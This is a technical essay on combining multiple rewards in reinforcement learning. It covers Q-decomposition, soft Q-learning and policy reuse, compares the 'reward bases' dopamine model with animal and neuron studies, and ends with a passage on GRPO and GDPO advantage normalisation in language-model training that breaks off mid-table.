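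The error can stop an agent from doing anything. Suppose a rat is at a junction with food, water and salt each one step away in a different direction. Each is worth 10, and γ = 0.9. If the rat steps towards the food, the food value is 10, but the water and salt values are only 8.1 each, because the rat would have to come back through the junction to reach them. The total is 26.2. If the rat stays put for one step, each value is 9, for a total of 27, because each is calculated as if the rat will set off for that reward on the next step. So the rat stays where it is, and it makes the same choice at every later step.

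Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent also adds values from separate Q-learners. It still did well in their simulations, so the error isn't always serious in practice.

### Learning the value of the joint behaviour

Russell and Zimdars proposed a remedy in 2003, in their work on Q-decomposition. Each part of the agent still learns about its own reward, but with Sarsa instead of Q-learning:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

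Here a′ is the action the whole agent takes next, which may not be the one part i rates highest. Since every part uses the same a′, the updates add up to exactly the Sarsa update for the total reward. The agent therefore learns as if it had a single reward. Like ordinary Sarsa, it reaches the best policy if it keeps trying every action and gradually settles on the ones it rates highest.

In the juice task, the agent learns to pick A on the left and C on the right. The values for left become 7 and 0, those for right become 0 and 9, and the totals are the correct 3.5 and 4.5. The rat at the junction would also start moving. It earns nothing while it stays put, so all three of its values for staying fall towards zero.

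The parts can also learn off-policy, without Sarsa, provided that every part's update uses the action with the highest total value as the next action. Either method works because all the parts are updated under the same assumption about the agent's future actions. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) compares several assumptions of this kind, including the one behind the junction problem, in which each part's update uses the action that has the highest value for that part alone.

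A shared assumption also matters when the separate values serve as explanations, as with the robot that broke a vase. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, splits rewards into meaningful types and uses them to explain briefly why an agent prefers one action to another. With values from separate Q-learners, the juice agent's explanation would be that going left brings 7 units of one juice and 3 of the other, which is false. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, builds separate values into actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value, to help designers find out why training has failed.

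### Why the values drift when priorities change

Q-decomposition gives the right values for the current weights. If the weights change, so does the agent's behaviour, and every part has to relearn. In the juice task, an agent that makes the best second choice for its current weights would learn these values:

| Weights during learning | Left: juice 1, juice 2 | Right: juice 1, juice 2 |
|---|---|---|
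| Only juice 1 counts | 7, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Equal | 7, 0 | 0, 9 |
| Only juice 2 counts | 1, 3 | 0, 9 |

Suppose the agent has learned while only juice 1 counted, and the weights then become equal. It now values left at 3.5 and right at (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it goes left, although right is worth 4.5. Its value for right is still based on picking option B there. With a step size of 0.1, it would have to go right nine times against its preference before it valued right above left.

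The basic reward bases model has the same weakness, because its updates also follow the agent's current behaviour.

The two kinds of error have a common source. The table below compares three values for the right path, depending on the weight on juice 1 (the rest goes to juice 2):

| Weight on juice 1 | True value | Separate Q-learning | Learned while only juice 1 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
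| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the true value is plotted against the weights, the graph bends upwards where the best second choice changes, whereas a weighted sum of two stored numbers always gives a straight line. Separate Q-learning gives the line joining the two ends of the graph, which is too high in between. On-policy learning gives a line that touches the graph at the current weights and is too low wherever another policy would be better. No single pair of numbers can be right for all weights unless the same policy is best for all of them.

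Mahajan and Seymour simulated the juice task, repeatedly switching the weights between the two juices. The Sarsa agent's values were unstable, and its estimate for one juice deteriorated while it pursued the other. Scaling the updates by the square of the drive, as Millidge and colleagues do, made the values more stable, but they did not always converge to the best ones. Learning less about a reward that the agent doesn't currently need therefore has an advantage, since the agent also forgets less about it. Scaling by the drive without squaring it hardly helped.

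Only tasks with at least two steps can reveal these differences. If the reward immediately follows a single choice, no later behaviour can affect the values, and all the methods reduce to the same simple learning rule. Mahajan and Seymour point out that several experiments on dopamine, and the models based on them, use one-step tasks. They propose testing animals on a two-step task with rapidly changing priorities. If pursuing one reward disrupted what an animal had learned about another, this would be evidence against their own theory and for on-policy models such as reward bases.

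### Replacing the maximum with a soft maximum

Their theory uses soft Q-learning, an off-policy method that changes what the agent maximises. The agent has a default policy, such as choosing at random, and pays a penalty for departing from it. The value of a state is then

V(s) = τ log (average of exp(Q(s, a)/τ))

where the average runs over the actions of the default policy. The temperature τ (tau) sets the size of the penalty. When τ is close to zero, V is almost the ordinary maximum, and when τ is very large, V is almost the plain average. The agent also chooses its actions partly at random, favouring those with higher values, so its values allow for the imperfect choices it will make later.

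Separately learned values can then produce an exact total, but only for a particular way of combining rewards:

r = τ log (w₁ exp(r₁/τ) + w₂ exp(r₂/τ))

The same formula, with Q in place of r, combines the values. To see why, suppose that all the rewards come at the end of the run. The exponential of each value is then an average of the exponentials of the final rewards. Adding and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then adding, which is not true of taking a maximum.

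With τ = 1, a random default policy and equal weights, the juice task gives

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Value for juice 1 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Value for juice 2 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| Combined value | 5.6 | 7.6 |

An agent that learned directly from the combined reward would learn the same values, 5.6 and 7.6, and would go right about 88% of the time.

The drawback is that the combined reward isn't a weighted sum. With equal weights and τ = 1, an outcome of (5, 5) is worth 5, while (10, 0) is worth about 9.3. The formula gives high values to outcomes that are excellent on one reward, even if they are poor on the other, so it would be a very bad fit for the mine's owner with two clients. A higher temperature brings the combined reward closer to a weighted sum. At τ = 100, (10, 0) is worth only 5.1. But the penalty is then so strong that the juice agent behaves almost at random, and goes right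 only 50.1% of the time.

*Composing value functions in reinforcement learning* (2019) proves that learned values can be combined exactly for a union of tasks, in which the agent has to achieve one goal or another, if rewards are undiscounted and the tasks come to an end. In a video game demonstration, an agent that had learned skills from the screen image combined them without further training. Earlier researchers had found only an approximate method for an intersection, in which the agent has to satisfy both goals. Adding the exponentials of the values is also inexact in general if the rewards being combined arrive before the task ends, or if chance affects the results of actions.

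The approximate method averages the soft values. Mahajan and Seymour cite a guarantee that this average is never too low, and that how far it is too high depends on how much the best policies for the separate rewards differ. In the juice task, those policies differ a lot. With τ = 1, an agent that averages its values goes right 53% of the time, compared with 71% for a soft agent that learns from the averaged reward directly.

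### Switching goals in four rooms

Mahajan and Seymour also tested soft Q-learning in a grid of four rooms with three goals. The agent always started in the same corner. It earned 5 points for reaching the current goal and lost 0.01 for each step. The priorities changed every 1,000 episodes. The soft agent earned the most reward on average over 30 runs.

The successor representation did worst when the agent had to return to a goal it had learned earlier, taking orders of magnitude more steps than either the soft agent or the Sarsa agent. Its table is accurate only while the agent keeps its current habits, and after 1,000 episodes of walking to one goal, those habits were of little use for reaching another. Soft Q-learning kept a stable value for each goal, whichever one the agent was pursuing.

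These results support learning off-policy when priorities change, but they are weaker evidence for the method of combining values. The agent pursued one goal at a time, so it mostly had to keep three sets of values intact and use the right one. Ordinary Q-learning also preserved its values for all three goals, although it did best only when it gradually made fewer random choices.

There is also some evidence that people don't use a soft maximum. In an experiment by Tomov and others (2021), participants played a trading game in which the prices of three resources changed from round to round. After 100 rounds with four sets of prices, they faced a new set. Mahajan and Seymour found that their model predicted different choices from the ones people tended to make. People's choices fitted a method that reuses whole policies, though only about 60% of participants had learned the game well enough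 to be included.

### Reusing whole policies

In that method, Barreto and others combine successor features with generalised policy improvement. The agent stores several policies and, for each one, a separate value for every reward. When the weights change, it calculates the weighted total for each action under each stored policy, and takes the action with the highest total:

choose the action a with the largest max over i of (w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a)), using the values of stored policy i

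Suppose the juice agent has stored one policy that is best for juice 1 and another that is best for juice 2. Their values are

| Stored policy | Left: juice 1, juice 2 | Right: juice 1, juice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for juice 1 | 7, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Best for juice 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 9 |

With equal weights, the two policies give totals of 3.5 and 2 for going left, and 2 and 4.5 for going right. The agent takes the higher total for each path, 3.5 and 4.5, and goes right. It learned from the same two juices as the separate Q-learners, but it never adds the juice 1 expected under one policy to the juice 2 expected under the other.

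Barreto and others proved that, if the stored values are accurate, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It can be better than all of them because the agent may follow different policies in different states. They also proved that the distance between the current weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on limits how far the behaviour can fall short of the best possible policy. This limit is loose when the discount factor γ is high, because it contains the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9. Errors in the stored values add to the shortfall.

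The agent can still miss a good compromise that none of its policies would choose. Suppose the left path offers (7, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 7), while the right path stays the same. On the left, the policy for juice 1 would pick (7, 0) and the policy for juice 2 would pick (0, 7). With a weight of 0.5 on each juice, both total 3.5, so the agent goes right for 4.5, even though (5, 5) on the left would have given it 5. A third policy trained with equal weights would find (5, 5), so the designer needs to know which weights are worth training on.

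In 2023, Alegre and others used generalised policy improvement to choose among the corner weights, which optimistic linear support also considers. Their method picks the corner weight where combining the stored policies already gives the largest gain over the best single policy.

If the right path were closed, for example, the two stored policies would each score 3.5 at equal weights. An agent that combined them would see the payoffs at the last step, take (5, 5) and score 5. That is 1.5 more than either stored policy scores, so a better policy for those weights certainly exists, and the method trains one.

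Alegre and others proved that the method finds a best policy for every weighted sum in a finite number of steps if each training run finds the best policy for its weights. If the runs don't find the best policies, the final error is still bounded. The agent must learn and store another set of values for each policy it adds, whereas the reward bases model needs only one set.

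## What happens when needs change: simulated agents and animals

Storing one value per reward is only an approximation once priorities change, but it may be good enough in practice. Millidge and colleagues tested this in a simulated room, a 6-by-6 grid with three objects, each of a different reward type. Only one object was valuable at a time. The agent repeatedly started in a random square and had to reach that object as quickly as possible. After a while, a different object became valuable.

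The reward bases agent and an agent with a successor representation did about equally well over a wide range of learning rates and intervals between changes in which object was valuable. Both did better than an ordinary temporal-difference learner, which had to relearn its values after every change, but they still needed some retraining each time. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the agents had too little experience to learn accurate values. Another likely cause is that both methods learn the value of the agent's current behaviour, which changes when the valuable object does.

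The ordinary learner was a weak baseline because it had no information about which object currently mattered, while the other two agents could use the new weights at once. A stronger version could include the current need in its state. With three possible needs, it would store 36 × 3 = 108 values, as many as the reward bases agent, and could switch immediately between needs it had met before. The reward bases agent would still learn faster, since it updates all three sets of values at every step.

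It could also handle mixtures of needs that it had not encountered before. The room task didn't test this, because only one object counted at a time. In a separate demonstration, Millidge and colleagues combined values learned from 1,000 random steps for an agent that wanted the second object half as much as the first and the third not at all. They showed the resulting map of values, but not how well an agent would do by following it.

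### A network for each need

Dulberg and colleagues simulated an agent whose needs changed at every step. Its world had four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. The agent had four bodily levels, which started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Staying near one resource raised one level while the other three kept falling. The agent saw only the nine squares around it and had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

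Dulberg and colleagues compared their modular agent, which has one deep Q-network per need, with a single network that received one reward for all four needs. They scored each agent by the average distance of its four levels from their targets during the second half of its life.

The agents differed most clearly in exploration. Learning agents usually begin by acting at random and gradually do so less often. The researchers varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better with a longer phase, while the modular agent did well at any length. Even with a phase of one step, after which it acted at random only one time in a hundred, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues had expected this because the modules lead one another to new places.

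In the second test, the researchers fixed one bodily level at 20 halfway through each agent's life, a value neither agent had met before. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, while the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and used the discount factor that worked best for the single network, which made the comparison fairer. But the modules received four separate rewards and the single network received only one, so we can't tell whether the modular agent benefited from having separate networks or from getting more detailed feedback. Testing a single network that predicted four separate values would help to settle this.

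The rewards also had different formulas. Each module's reward was the fall in the square of its own level's distance from the target. The single network's reward followed the formula of Keramati and Gutkin, here the fall in the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. For their animal that is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, the two designs compare as follows:

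| | One unit of food | One unit of water |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the single network | 4.93 | 0.06 |
| Total reward for the modules | 5 | 1 |
| Improvement in the researchers' score | 1 | 1 |

The larger need almost cancels the single network's reward for dealing with the smaller one, although the score counted both equally.

This difference matters even more in the second test. A level stuck at 20 is 15 units from its target, so it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the square root. Correcting another level that is 1 unit off target would normally earn the single network a reward of 1, but with one level stuck it earns only √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. If the simulation used the published formula throughout, the single network may have lost control partly because it earned almost no reward for correcting the other levels. The modules' rewards for the other three needs did not change.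 Training the single network on the sum of the modules' rewards would be a fairer comparison.

The follow-up paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, reports that modular agents also coped better in a range of changing environments. It attributes this to their exploration and to more efficient representations.

### Rats that suddenly need salt

Animals can adapt to a need they have never had before. Researchers can test this by creating a need for salt, because laboratory animals almost never run short of it, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out.

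Robinson and Berridge did this with rats in 2013. When one lever slid out of the wall, the rat received a pleasant sugar solution in its mouth, and when another appeared, it received an extremely salty one. The rats learned to approach the first lever and avoid the second. The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it at once, before tasting the salt again.

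An ordinary temporal-difference learner would have kept avoiding the salt lever until it tasted the salt again, because its values change only with experience.

In Millidge and colleagues' simulation, the reward bases agent instead learned that the salt lever brought 1 unit of salt. Its drive for salt was −1 during training, so the lever was worth −1. After the simulated injection, the drive and the lever's value both rose to 0.5. The simulation shows that an agent with a separate record of salt can reverse its preference, but it doesn't predict how strong the new preference will be, because the researchers chose 0.5 to match the rats' behaviour.

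The idea that need acts directly on learned cues is older than the reward bases model. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a cue for food is much more attractive to a hungry animal than to a full one. The reward bases model adds a proposal about what the brain stores. This matters for salt, because if the brain stored only a value of −1, multiplying it by any positive level of need would still give a negative number.

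Dopamine's role in causing the change is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt when an animal is short of it. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in motivation, did not affect the animals' appetite for salt. Shutting down the nucleus accumbens itself did reduce their motivation for it. The region may therefore hold information about salt, but the receptor-blocking result counts against Millidge and colleagues' suggestion that dopamine tells the striatum how strong each need is. However, drinking salt water and approaching a lever are different tasks and might rely on different mechanisms.

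### After a meal of pellets or sugar water

More commonly, a reward becomes less attractive after the animal has had a lot of it. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, studied eight hungry rats with two levers, one for food pellets and one for a sugar solution. Before some sessions, the rats had an hour of free access to one of the rewards, and they then preferred the other. Electrodes measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens during each session.

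Occasionally a lever gave four times the usual amount, or the other reward. Millidge and colleagues simulated this with a version of their model that multiplies each prediction error by the current drive. In their simulation, a lever gave one unit of its usual reward 80% of the time, one unit of the other reward 15% of the time and four units of its usual reward 5% of the time. The agent so learned to expect 0.8 + 4 × 0.05 = 1 unit of the usual reward and 0.15 units of the other.

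Suppose a rat has just filled up on sugar solution, and its drives are 1 for food and 0.2 for sugar. Adding the two scaled errors gives these dopamine responses:

| Event | When the reward is food | When the reward is sugar |
|---|---|---|
| The lever for this reward appears | 1.03 | 0.35 |
| The lever gives this reward as usual | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| The lever gives four times as much | 2.97 | 0.45 |
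| This reward arrives from the other lever | 0.65 | −0.83 |

When the food lever appears, for example, the response is 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 1.03. An ordinary learner that had valued both rewards equally would have stored a value of 1.15 for each lever, so it would respond equally to both until it had tasted the rewards again.

The measurements showed several of these patterns. Dopamine rose more after an unexpectedly large reward if the rat still wanted that reward, and it rose after a surprise switch only if the new reward was the one the rat wanted. The model also reproduced the main differences in size, although Millidge and colleagues chose the two drives to fit the same eight measurements.

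The first trial matters most because the rats had not yet received either reward from a lever in their new state. Dopamine was already lower after the lever for the unwanted reward appeared than after the other lever did. Each trial began with a cue that indicated which lever would appear five seconds later. On the first trial, dopamine after this cue was lower than in an ordinary session for both rewards, and the fall was no greater for the unwanted one. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that the rats needed some experience in the new state to fully update the value of the cues. Millidge and colleagues modelled only the response to the lever, but their model also predicts a selective response to the cue, since the cue and the lever predict the same reward.

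The rats began the next ordinary session with their original dopamine responses, even though they had just spent a session learning that one reward was worth less. We would expect this if the brain keeps the amounts and changes only the weights. It would also make sense if the brain stores separate values for when the rat is hungry and when it is full, because the rats already knew both states by then.

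It is also unclear which reward types the model should include. Pellets and sugar solution are both food, so if the reward types are nutrients, a large meal of pellets should make sugar less valuable. But dopamine after the sugar cue was higher than in an ordinary session. Millidge and colleagues avoid the problem by giving pellets and sugar separate reward types. A rat full of dry pellets may also have been thirsty, which would make any liquid more attractive.

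### Learning while hungry

Millidge and colleagues scale prediction errors by the drive because of evidence that hunger affects what animals learn. In one experiment they cite, fish chose a stimulus they had first met while hungry much more often than an equally tasty alternative they had first met while full. In another, researchers trained animals to expect food after a cue. In later tests, dopamine neurons in the animals trained while hungry responded to the cue and not to the food, as the standard theory predicts after learning. In the animals trained while full, dopamine neurons responded only to the food, as if the animals had not learned.

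With scaled errors, a full animal learns more slowly than a hungry one but eventually reaches the same values, so the difference between them should disappear with enough training. A theory in which the brain stores how good the food was at the time predicts a lasting difference. Training full and hungry animals until their behaviour stopped changing would help to distinguish the two theories.

Need may also act on learned values rather than directly on food. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, researchers switched on mouse neurons that normally cause hunger. This increased the dopamine response to familiar food but not to a plastic tube. The response to a new food was small at first and grew substantially once the mice had some experience with it. We would expect this if the brain multiplies hunger by a learned value, since hunger can't amplify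 a value the animal hasn't learned yet.

### Planning or a stored amount

The usual explanation for instant changes in preference is planning. A rat that plans knows that the salt lever leads to salt water and works out that salt water would now be good. A rat that uses reward bases knows only that the lever brings 1 unit of salt. Both would go to the lever, so Robinson and Berridge's experiment can't show which method the rats used.

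A change in the world could distinguish a rat that plans from one that uses reward bases. Suppose a lever opens a door to a box of salt, and the experimenter shows the rat, away from the lever, that the box is now empty. A planning rat would lose interest in the lever at once, but a reward bases rat would keep its stored salt value for the lever until it used the lever again.

Millidge and colleagues argue, partly from evidence in fruit flies, that planning isn't necessary, though they don't deny that mammals plan. In flies, separate dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events. These neurons connect mainly to output neurons in the same compartment of the mushroom body, the region where flies form memories of smells. This is close to the simplest version of the reward bases model, which has a separate circuit for each reward type. But mammals have very different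 brains, so the fly evidence doesn't show that they use the same arrangement.

Need may also affect planning and simpler learning differently. In 2021, van Swieten and others found that hunger improved actions based on past reinforcement but not planned ones. Millidge and colleagues suggest from this that animals may rely more on the simpler system when their needs are urgent.

*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports results that are hard for every account to explain. Rats learned that a tone predicted a pellet. They then either got no food or had half an hour to eat pellets or their ordinary chow. After either meal, the dopamine response to the tone fell, even before the rats had heard the tone with a pellet again. The response to the pellet itself did not fall. Once the tone and pellets were paired again, the response to the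 tone quickly returned to its earlier level, although the rats had just eaten.

Robke and colleagues argue that a planner would have distinguished between the two meals, since only one was the food the tone predicted. I'm not sure this follows. In a separate test, the rats also pressed a lever for pellets less often after either meal, so eating chow may simply have made pellets less valuable to them.

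The reward bases model doesn't fit all three results either. In the basic version, errors don't depend on the drive, so the response to the tone should not fall. If the drive scales the errors, the response to an unexpected pellet should fall too, and the response to the tone should stay low for as long as the rat is full. Robke and colleagues conclude that either dopamine reflects a mixture of planning and simpler learning, or neither idea describes it well.

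### Nineteen neurons from one monkey

If the brain learns separate values from separate errors, dopamine neurons should differ in which rewards they respond to. Millidge and colleagues found only one published study that recorded single dopamine neurons while an animal saw cues for different types of reward. It was a 2014 paper by Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, reporting that these neurons respond to how much an animal likes a reward. Most of the data came from different juices, but one monkey also worked for banana, which provided data from 19 neurons.

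The monkey saw one of five pictures, each followed by a different reward. From its earlier choices, the researchers had estimated how much it liked each one:

| Reward | Value to the monkey |
|---|---|
| 0.9 ml of juice | 1.0 |
| 0.5 ml of juice | 0.5 |
| 0.2 ml of juice | 0.1 |
| 1.5 g of banana | 0.7 |
| 0.3 g of banana | 0.05 |

If all five pictures are equally likely, the average value is 0.47. The largest juice reward and the largest banana reward are both worth more than that, so a neuron that signals an ordinary prediction error should respond positively to both pictures. For a neuron that signals errors only about juice, the average would be (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.1)/5 = 0.32. The picture for the largest juice reward would produce an error of 0.68, and the picture for the largest banana reward an error of −0.32, because it means that no juice is coming. One of the recorded neurons behaved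 like this, with activity that fell below its normal rate after the picture for the largest banana reward.

Across the 19 neurons, there was almost no correlation between the responses to the best juice and the best banana. Millidge and colleagues shuffled the trials for these two rewards 1,000 times, and the correlation was higher every time. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value depended significantly on whether the reward was juice or banana. At the threshold they used, about one neuron would show this by chance.

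They also checked other explanations. The monkey's tastes might have changed from day to day, but a neuron that responded only to value and one that responded mostly to juice were recorded on the same day. Each neuron's preference also stayed fairly stable from the first half of its recording to the second. A statistical model with a separate response to each picture explained the data less efficiently than one based on value and reward type, so the pictures' appearance probably wasn't the cause.

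Even so, the sample is very small. All the neurons came from one animal in an experiment designed for another purpose, and the type of reward is tied to just five pictures. Millidge and colleagues call their test preliminary. The monkey also wanted both rewards throughout, so the data can't show whether the neurons' responses change when a need changes.

### Food and water in mice

Later studies in mice have recorded more neurons. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) imaged dopamine neurons while water or liquid food entered the stomach through a tube, so that the mice could not taste it. How strongly a neuron responded to water was unrelated to how strongly it responded to food. This supports the idea that separate needs have separate signals.

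The signals were slow, however. After thirsty mice drank, 39% of the neurons became active about ten minutes later, as the water reached the blood. Grove and colleagues found that mice could learn to prefer whichever of two drinks rehydrated them better, but not if the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after the mice drank. Signals like these could teach the brain what a food or drink does for the body, but they don't show how dopamine neurons respond to a cue before the animal has eaten or drunk anything.

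Some of the same researchers tested such cues in Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*. One tone meant that a mouse could get food by poking its nose into one port, and another meant that it could get water from a second port. The mice had gone without either food or water overnight. Most neurons responded to both tones:

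| | Hungry mice | Thirsty mice |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 84 | 69 |
| Active after both tones | 72% | 62% |
| Average peak after the food tone | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Average peak after the water tone | 0.51 | 2.02 |

(The peaks are in standard deviations.) Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other, with correlations of about 0.5. The correlation in the monkey was near zero, but it came from many fewer neurons. Part of the correlation here could reflect stronger signals from some cells than from others, but the results give little support to the idea that most dopamine neurons specialise in one need.

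The effect of need was nevertheless specific. When Mamaligas and colleagues activated hunger neurons in mice that had eaten and drunk freely, the average response to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. They point out that a general increase in the excitability of dopamine neurons would have raised both responses. The brain therefore probably adjusts the information about food before it reaches the dopamine neurons.

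The mixed-signal version of the reward bases model can accommodate this, since its neurons receive rewards that the drives have already scaled. But if each neuron's shares of food and water were independent, the two responses should be roughly uncorrelated. The positive correlation suggests that neurons with a large share of one tend to have a large share of the other. The brain would produce a similar pattern if it calculated a single total value, adjusted for need, before sending it to the dopamine neurons. The averages include many trials in each state, so they don't show what happened the first time the mice heard a tone in a new state.

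### Different neurons, one value

Different neurons could respond to different rewards even if the brain keeps only one value. In a model by Lee and others (2024), each dopamine neuron receives information about only some features of a situation because of how the brain is wired. Together, the neurons signal one ordinary prediction error, which updates a single value.

Recordings like those from the monkey can't easily distinguish reward bases from a single learned value. Even if the animal adds everything into one value, one neuron could receive the part that comes from pictures of juice and another the part that comes from pictures of banana, so a banana picture would excite only the second. According to Millidge and colleagues, a change in need can distinguish the two accounts, because a single learned value has to be relearned whenever the animal's needs change.

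Planning can also produce instant changes in behaviour, so observing such changes does not rule it out. Finding varied neurons does not rule out Lee and others' account either. A stronger test would follow the same dopamine neurons as an animal experiences a need for the first time. Mamaligas and colleagues could not reliably match neurons across days, so they could not compare each neuron's responses in hunger and in thirst.

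Dopamine neurons also differ in ways unrelated to reward type. In one well-known theory, distributional reinforcement learning, different neurons help the brain learn different parts of the range of possible rewards, from poor to very good. This could explain why some neurons respond more optimistically than others, but not why some respond more to juice, or why these preferences change with need. An animal could also learn a separate range of outcomes for each reward type, which would combine the two ideas. Other dopamine neurons respond to movement, threats or the sensory features of a reward. The brain may also treat rewards and punishments differently. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, silencing dopamine neurons stopped mice from learning to prefer a flavour that came with sugar, but not from learning to avoid another flavour.

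*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* offers another explanation for the salt results, using Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which reward is how much closer the body moves to its set-points. The model can explain why the taste of salt produces more dopamine when an animal needs salt. It has more difficulty explaining why a rat approaches a lever before tasting any salt, unless the rat also stores how much salt the lever brings.

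All of these accounts need a circuit that can calculate a prediction error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence for one. Campbell and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the nucleus accumbens of untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation started and dipped when it stopped, as a temporal-difference error would if the stimulated neurons represented value. During steady stimulation, dopamine stayed slightly below its normal level, which also fits the theory, since a constant expectation of reward that never arrives should produce a small negative error. From the size of these responses, they estimated a discount factor of about 0.53 per second.

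The experiment did not compare reward types, so it doesn't show whether the brain has one such circuit or several working in parallel. Several are at least anatomically possible. Millidge and colleagues note that dopamine acts only within about a thousandth of a millimetre of where it is released, and that the branches of a single dopamine neuron cover, on average, less than 3% of the striatum on one side of the brain. Researchers could use Campbell and colleagues' method to test the idea if they first identified neurons in the nucleus accumbens that respond mainly to food or mainly to water. If the reward bases model is right, stimulating the two groups should produce errors in partly different sets of dopamine neurons, and making the animal hungry should increase only the errors from the food group.

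## Several rewards in language-model training

The developers of a language model have to choose the weights on its rewards, whereas an animal's needs set them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt and receives several rewards for the whole answer. Simple programs can check whether the answer is correct, follows the required format and stays within a length limit. For qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, developers mostly use reward models, which are networks trained on people's comparisons of answers.

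According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the usual approach is to add up the rewards and train on the total. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, learned from a mixture of rewards for correct outcomes and consistent use of one language, and penalties for length. Other methods combine the rewards later: when the algorithm calculates an update, when a developer merges several trained models, or when a user states a preference in the prompt.

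### Adding the rewards first

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and others introduced in 2024, compares answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example 16.
2. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards.
3. It turns each total into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer is than the rest of its group: advantage = (total − group mean) / group standard deviation.
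4. It adjusts the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages become less likely.

The group mean takes the place of a learned value, so the developer doesn't have to train a second network to predict rewards.

Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for using the right format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the better answer has an advantage of 0.5/0.71, or about 0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so its advantage is 1/1.41, again about 0.71. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which one scored higher.

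Larger groups of answers lose less information about the rewards. If three answers have totals of 0, 1 and 2, their advantages are −1, 0 and 1, so the answer that earned both rewards still has a higher advantage than the answer that earned one. The lost information is mainly about differences between prompts, because a prompt whose best answer earned both rewards may affect training no more than a prompt whose best answer earned one.

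One remedy is to leave out the division, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does. The two advantages in the example are then 0.5 and 1. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a small model learning to use software tools, none of its test answers had the required format, compared with 76% after ordinary GRPO.

### Normalising each reward separately

Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues proposed in January 2026, changes the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group and adds the results afterwards. With two answers, this gives the better one the following advantages:

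| Rewards of the two answers (correct, format) | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Under GDPO, an answer that beats its rival on both rewards counts twice as much as one that wins on one reward and ties on the other. GDPO then normalises the answers' summed scores across all the prompts in a training batch, which preserves this two-to-one ratio and keeps the updates a similar size however many rewards there are.

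Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to keeping information that is lost when the rewards are added first, since many different combinations then get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, proves that answers in the same group become indistinguishable if their weighted sums are equal. But a developer who gives two rewards equal weight has already decided that earning one is as good as earning the other, so treating such answers alike isn't obviously a fault.

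GDPO also sometimes gives the same advantage to answers with different rewards. Suppose two of three answers are correct but badly formatted, and the third is wrong but well formatted. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for correctness, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for format. With equal weights, these add up to an advantage of zero for every answer, whereas Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to give these answers non-zero advantages.

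The more important difference is that GDPO changes the trade-off. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that it in effect divides each reward's weight by how much that reward varies within the group. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short enough, and that the one long answer is correct. With equal weights, the advantages are

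| Answer | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and short | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correct but too long | −0.85 | −2.78 |

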